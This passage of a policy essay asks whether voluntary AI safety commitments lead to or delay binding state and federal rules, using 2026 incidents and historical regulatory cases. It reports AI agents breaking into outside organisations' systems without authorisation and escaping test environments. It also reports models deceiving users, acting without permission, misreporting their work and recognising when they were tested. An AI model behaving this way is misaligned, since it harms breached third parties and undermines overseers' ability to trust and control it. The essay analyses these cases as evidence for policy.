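Both companies also stopped some work without being ordered to. Anthropic halted all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the day its review found the first suspicious runs. It later disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated test environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach.

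OpenAI's second pause was broader. After the September incident it stopped all training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models, and abandoned the model involved. During the pause it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the new flaws they found. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October.

A regulator would have struggled to act as fast as the companies did. The European Commission sent its questions about these incidents on 6 November, more than three months after Anthropic halted its evaluations. But the companies paused only after something had gone wrong, and each decided for itself when to resume.

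On 28 September, OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests showed the model behaving deceptively, acting without users' permission and misreporting what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had not met the company's standards in these areas (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior*).

This is close to the kind of case that studies of company promises have lacked, in which a developer finds that its model falls short of the company's own standard and accepts a cost. But the cost was probably modest, because OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had released that month. OpenAI had also set the standard itself.

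OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Its safety document, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests, but the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Inaccurate reporting was one of the reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1, so outsiders need a comparison with that model to judge whether OpenAI kept to the same standard. The quoted passages compare the new model only with GPT-6. They also report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good results less reassuring whoever runs the test.

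### The missing comparison group

When the first two disclosures came out, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". Since then, Google and Meta have disclosed that their agents also got into outside systems, and by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

These disclosures show that the problem is real and that checks before release don't cover much of it. They don't show whether voluntary testing made incidents rarer. OpenAI and Anthropic had the oldest testing agreements and have disclosed some of the most serious cases. Their disclosures aren't evidence that the agreements made them careless, because the two companies also build some of the most capable models, run many hacking tests and have searched their records for incidents, which a developer that didn't search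 would have missed.

Suppose one company reviews a million runs and reports ten break-ins, while another reviews 50,000 and reports two. The second company's rate is higher, at 40 per million runs compared with 10, even though the first looks worse in the news. The rates would be comparable only if both companies gave their agents similar tasks and counted the same kinds of events.

Successes are just as hard to count. Nobody knows how many attackers would have found the ChatGPT Agent flaws, or whether OpenAI's own staff would have found them a week later. In Anthropic's incidents, the newest of the three models stopped after identifying its target as real, while the oldest carried on. Anthropic says this is consistent with more advanced models responding better, but that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

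The incidents also provide little evidence about binding rules. No federal bill was in force at the time, and the EU had barely begun to enforce its law, so researchers cannot compare OpenAI and Anthropic with similar developers under an enforced duty. If developers published how many runs they reviewed, how many break-ins they found and how long they took to notify the victims, researchers could at least compare the same company before and after a new duty took effect.

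## Whether voluntary measures lead to binding rules or delay them

California has required large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework since January 2026, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. The companies' earlier voluntary commitments may have helped produce these laws, or may have delayed and weakened them.

### What each view predicts

Political complements lead to law and political substitutes delay it, so the two views predict different things.

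| What to look at | If voluntary measures lead to law | If they delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Company pledges | Legislators copy them into statutes | Legislators cite them as a reason to wait |
| Tests and standards | Regulators reuse them | Companies ask for participation to count as compliance |
| Company lobbying | Companies that made pledges want their competitors bound too | Companies oppose new duties, or want a federal law that overrides state ones |
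| Legislative activity | More laws pass | Fewer laws pass |

Two of these signs are easy to misread. A company may support a law because it is weak, and a federal law that overrides state laws (preemption) may replace them with duties that are just as strict. The duties developers have once the lobbying is over matter more than either sign.

### From company frameworks to state law

California's first attempt, SB 1047, went well beyond what companies had promised. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, required outside audits and set penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, rising to 30% for repeat offences. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, reprinted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), he cited the guidance being written by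 the US AI Safety Institute as an example of evidence-based work. This slightly supports the view that voluntary measures delay binding rules, but Newsom also wrote that California might need its own law if Congress did not act.

He signed a narrower bill, SB 53, a year later. By then the leading developers had been publishing safety frameworks for up to two years. SB 53 requires a company to write, publish and comply with such a framework if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and has over $500 million in yearly revenue. The office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, said in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments". The framework must also describe how the company uses national and international standards, so NIST's guidance can become part of a document that the state can enforce.

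The law lets each company largely decide what its framework contains. Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to the committee, they dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and let companies report the risks of internally used models to the state confidentially instead of publishing them. They also limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. California therefore probably could not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face or Medicare break-ins, in which nobody was hurt. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls is reportable even if nobody is injured, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

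Anthropic said SB 53 would ensure that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments as competition intensified. The company wrote a separate compliance framework for the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic removed the pledge to pause from the voluntary policy. SB 53 doesn't require developers to promise a pause, so Anthropic's most demanding promise never became a legal duty.

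New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul thought it was not specific enough and negotiated amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the final version takes its language on frameworks from the California law but sets a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first law to require independent audits of frontier developers.

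| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
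| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

According to Dougherty (2026), lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. A developer that wants to sell nationally will find it hard to avoid all three.

The bills' history suggests that the voluntary measures helped legislators, who found it easier to require what companies were already doing. Every state kept the requirements for published frameworks and reports on new models, which the leading companies already produced. Two of the three bills lost their requirements for outside audits, which were not yet normal practice. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York dropped its audit requirement after months of negotiation heavily influenced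 by industry. But legislators also protected whistleblowers and required incident reports, and neither measure simply copied an established industry practice.

Trade groups argued that Illinois's audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, settled methods or agreed safety standards. That objection would have been much weaker if NIST or an industry body had written those methods. As the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out, the audit checks only whether a developer followed its own framework, so it is of little use when that framework is vague.

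### Using a voluntary agreement to avoid a law

The clearest evidence for the view that voluntary measures delay binding rules is a letter OpenAI sent to Newsom in August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant with its state requirements if the developer signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had announced that it would sign the Code and already had an agreement with the Commerce Department's testing center, so it was asking for two voluntary steps to count in place of a new duty.

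The letter had a reasonable argument that a second test by California might add little, because federal testers can use classified information and national security expertise that a state doesn't have. But SB 53 mainly requires publication, incident reports and whistleblower protection, which the federal agreements don't provide.

California didn't grant the request in that form. State officials may accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of part of SB 53, but only if its requirements are at least as strict. Illinois has a similar rule, and Morrison Foerster notes that the federal requirements must include independent audits. Under these clauses, companies could meet a legal duty by following voluntary federal guidance, if it is strict enough. The voluntary cyber review under Executive Order 14409 would not qualify in its present form, because it requires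 neither incident reports nor audits.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Republicans in Congress first tried to stop state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast.

Trump then tried to discourage the laws with Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that a president has no authority to cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order relies on lawsuits and funding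 conditions, which suggests that its drafters knew this.

Federal pressure seems to have had more effect elsewhere. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that a Republican bill on frontier models was "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Doug Fiefia, who wrote the bill, later beat a sitting state senator in a primary and plans to reintroduce it. In May, Colorado replaced a broader AI law with a weaker one based on notices, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department.

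The congressional drafts of 2026 are harder to classify. The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. But it would have required large developers to publish frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Supporters could see this as the last step from company practice to national law. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that it would turn the minimum set by the states into a maximum, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter that month opposing the three-year override. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft, would override fewer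 state laws, and Trahan now wants it to leave stricter state laws in place.

The main argument for preemption is that following many different state laws is expensive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would come from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster, a figure that depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, the group's president, Matt Schruers, makes the more modest argument that if states define AI products differently, small companies may leave the states where compliance is hardest.

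Preempting state rules does not show that voluntary testing has displaced law. The administration objects to those rules mostly because they burden companies and differ from one another, and it attacked them six months before it created the voluntary cyber review. Its preference for light regulation could explain both policies without one having caused the other.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic want mandatory rules

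On 9 September 2026, thirteen months after his letter to Newsom, Lehane called for mandatory national rules. He wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments" (Lehane, 2026). He listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws OpenAI had supported, and endorsed four more California bills, including two on outside assessors and auditors. He wrote that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these before but had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

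OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism," in which states adopt similar safeguards and Congress eventually turns them into national law. This is close to what the complement view predicts. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed and has since sent Congress a draft federal bill.

Both companies also have commercial reasons to want rules. A law would bind their rivals too, and Anthropic (2025) wrote that without one, competition could give developers growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. A law also adds little work for a company that already does most of what it requires, and Anthropic said SB 53 would formalise existing practice. A federal law could replace several state ones. Anthropic's draft would also limit the government's power to suspend its models, as the Commerce Department did in June.

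The timing of OpenAI's call for mandatory rules may also matter. Both companies were preparing to go public at the time, according to *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Star. Investors tend to prefer predictable rules, and a company whose agents have just broken into other organisations' computers has a reason to look responsible.

Both companies want the main duties to apply only to the biggest developers, so the rules would mostly bind their closest competitors. This fits badly with the common suspicion that large companies want rules to keep out small ones.

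An Illinois bill shows why company support for "regulation" needs scrutiny. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have protected developers from some liability for catastrophic harm. Fortune (2026) reported that experts thought it too weak to pass. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that Lehane later called OpenAI's blanket support an oversight and said the company had never supported the liability shield. OpenAI and Anthropic then both backed SB 315, although Capitol News Illinois reported that Anthropic had also supported a stricter plan.

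A company's support for a legal duty means more when that duty would have burdened the company. OpenAI now wants the law to require developers to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose protected systems their models break into during development or testing. That requirement would have applied to OpenAI itself in the Medicare case, so supporting it is better evidence of a real change of position than supporting a duty to publish frameworks, which it published anyway.

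### Money laundering: the Financial Action Task Force

Voluntary guidance has become law in fields with a longer history than AI policy. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in July 1989 to fight money laundering, and in April 1990 the task force published forty non-binding recommendations, such as requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. The European Community put many of them into a 1991 directive that its member states had to carry out, and the task force's members began to review one another's laws.

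The decisive step for countries outside the group came in June 2000, when the task force published a list of 15 "non-cooperative" countries and territories, including Russia, Israel and the Bahamas. It told its members' banks to take special care with business from them, which made ordinary banking slower and more expensive for those listed. Israel passed a money laundering law within two months, and Russia passed one the next year. By October 2006 the task force had removed every name from the list. The task force had changed many countries' laws, but it is much less clear how far those laws reduced money laundering.

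### Bank capital: the Basel accord

The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from rich countries, published its first capital accord in July 1988. Banks were to hold capital of at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk, by the end of 1992. A bank needed $8 billion of capital for $100 billion in ordinary company loans, and $4 billion for the same amount in home mortgages, which had half the weight.

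The accord had no legal force, but the supervisors who wrote it already had legal power over their own banks and could make the ratio binding at home. The European Community adopted its version in 1989, and more than 100 countries eventually used the standard.

Binding law also came before the accord. After the Latin American debt crisis began in 1982, Congress told US regulators to set minimum capital levels and press other countries to do the same. American banks then complained that foreign rivals could operate with less capital. In January 1987 the United States and Britain proposed a joint standard, and the prospect that they would apply it to foreign banks in New York and London encouraged Japan and others to negotiate. The US law thus led to a voluntary international standard, which other countries then made binding.

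### Export controls: the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement began work in 1996 with 33 states. Its members agree on lists of weapons and goods with both civilian and military uses, and each state controls exports of those items under its own law. The lists become binding when a government adopts them, as the EU does for all its members. But every member must agree to any change in the lists, and each government makes its own licensing decisions and faces no penalty if it is lax.

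In December 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary export control agreement, added systems for creating and controlling "intrusion software", which is used to break into computers, to their control list. The EU made the control binding from the end of 2014. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015, security researchers and companies objected that it would stop them from sharing information about software flaws across borders. The United States asked the other members to revise the text, and they narrowed it in 2017. Commerce published its rule only in October 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement.

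The need for unanimity has become a bigger problem since Russia, a member, invaded Ukraine in 2022. Several other members have since introduced similar controls on advanced chip technology outside the arrangement.

### What AI has in common with these cases

As in banking in 1988, a few countries are home to nearly all the important companies in frontier AI. The EU can also make access to its large market depend on following its rules, as New York and London could with theirs. The United States has even more leverage over countries that need American chips or models, but it has used this leverage mostly for export controls and supply-chain security.

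AI lacks a measure as useful as the capital ratio. The three state laws all use a threshold of 10^26 operations to determine which models they cover, not whether those models are safe. American bank supervisors could also turn the accord into rules, whereas the Commerce Department's testing center has no power to regulate. The EU's AI Office is closer to a bank supervisor. The international network of testing institutes doesn't grade its members' laws, so it has no equivalent of the task force's list.

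Regulating AI's hacking abilities looks more like controlling exports of intrusion software under the Wassenaar Arrangement. The same ability helps attackers and defenders, governments want to keep some of their knowledge secret, and a badly drafted rule could stop researchers from fixing the flaws it is supposed to protect against.

These cases can't show how often voluntary guidance becomes law. They are well known partly because many governments adopted the guidance, while codes that never became law are studied less. In the two cases where guidance went furthest toward becoming law, countries or banks that stayed out faced consequences that the text of the guidance did not impose.

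### Incidents, elections and other explanations

The three state laws followed the companies' pledges, but the pledges didn't necessarily cause them. California's legislature already wanted a law in 2024, when it passed SB 1047, which was much stricter than the later SB 53 and its reliance on company frameworks. The pledges probably affected the content of SB 53 more than whether California passed a law at all. They may have helped SB 53 avoid a veto like the one that stopped SB 1047, and may also have limited what it required.

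The break-ins of 2026 can't explain these laws, because Illinois Governor Pritzker signed the last of them on 6 July, ten days before Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. The break-ins better explain what came next. Representative Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted its role, and OpenAI called for mandatory rules seven weeks after that. The FRONTIER Act appeared on the same day as Lieu's bill, but its sponsors had released their first draft in June, before Hugging Face's announcement.

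The November elections came too late to affect the state laws, but party control may have mattered earlier. Democrats governed all three states, and the strongest opposition came from a Republican White House. The Utah bill complicates that explanation, because Republicans supported it until the White House intervened.

The overall legislative record is inconclusive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, so company pledges did not stop state legislatures from acting. But most of those bills did not concern frontier models, and one year's count can't show a trend. Congress has passed no law on frontier safety in the more than three years since the first White House commitments. That is consistent with the view that voluntary measures delay binding rules, but Congress has also failed for years to pass a general privacy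 law, so ordinary deadlock could also explain the inaction.

The laws that states pass in the next year may help distinguish between some of these explanations. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. If those states copy only the duties that companies already accept, voluntary practice will seem to limit the law as well as supply its content. If they also require safety audits of models, or create a power to stop a model's release, the elections and the incidents will probably have mattered more than voluntary practice.
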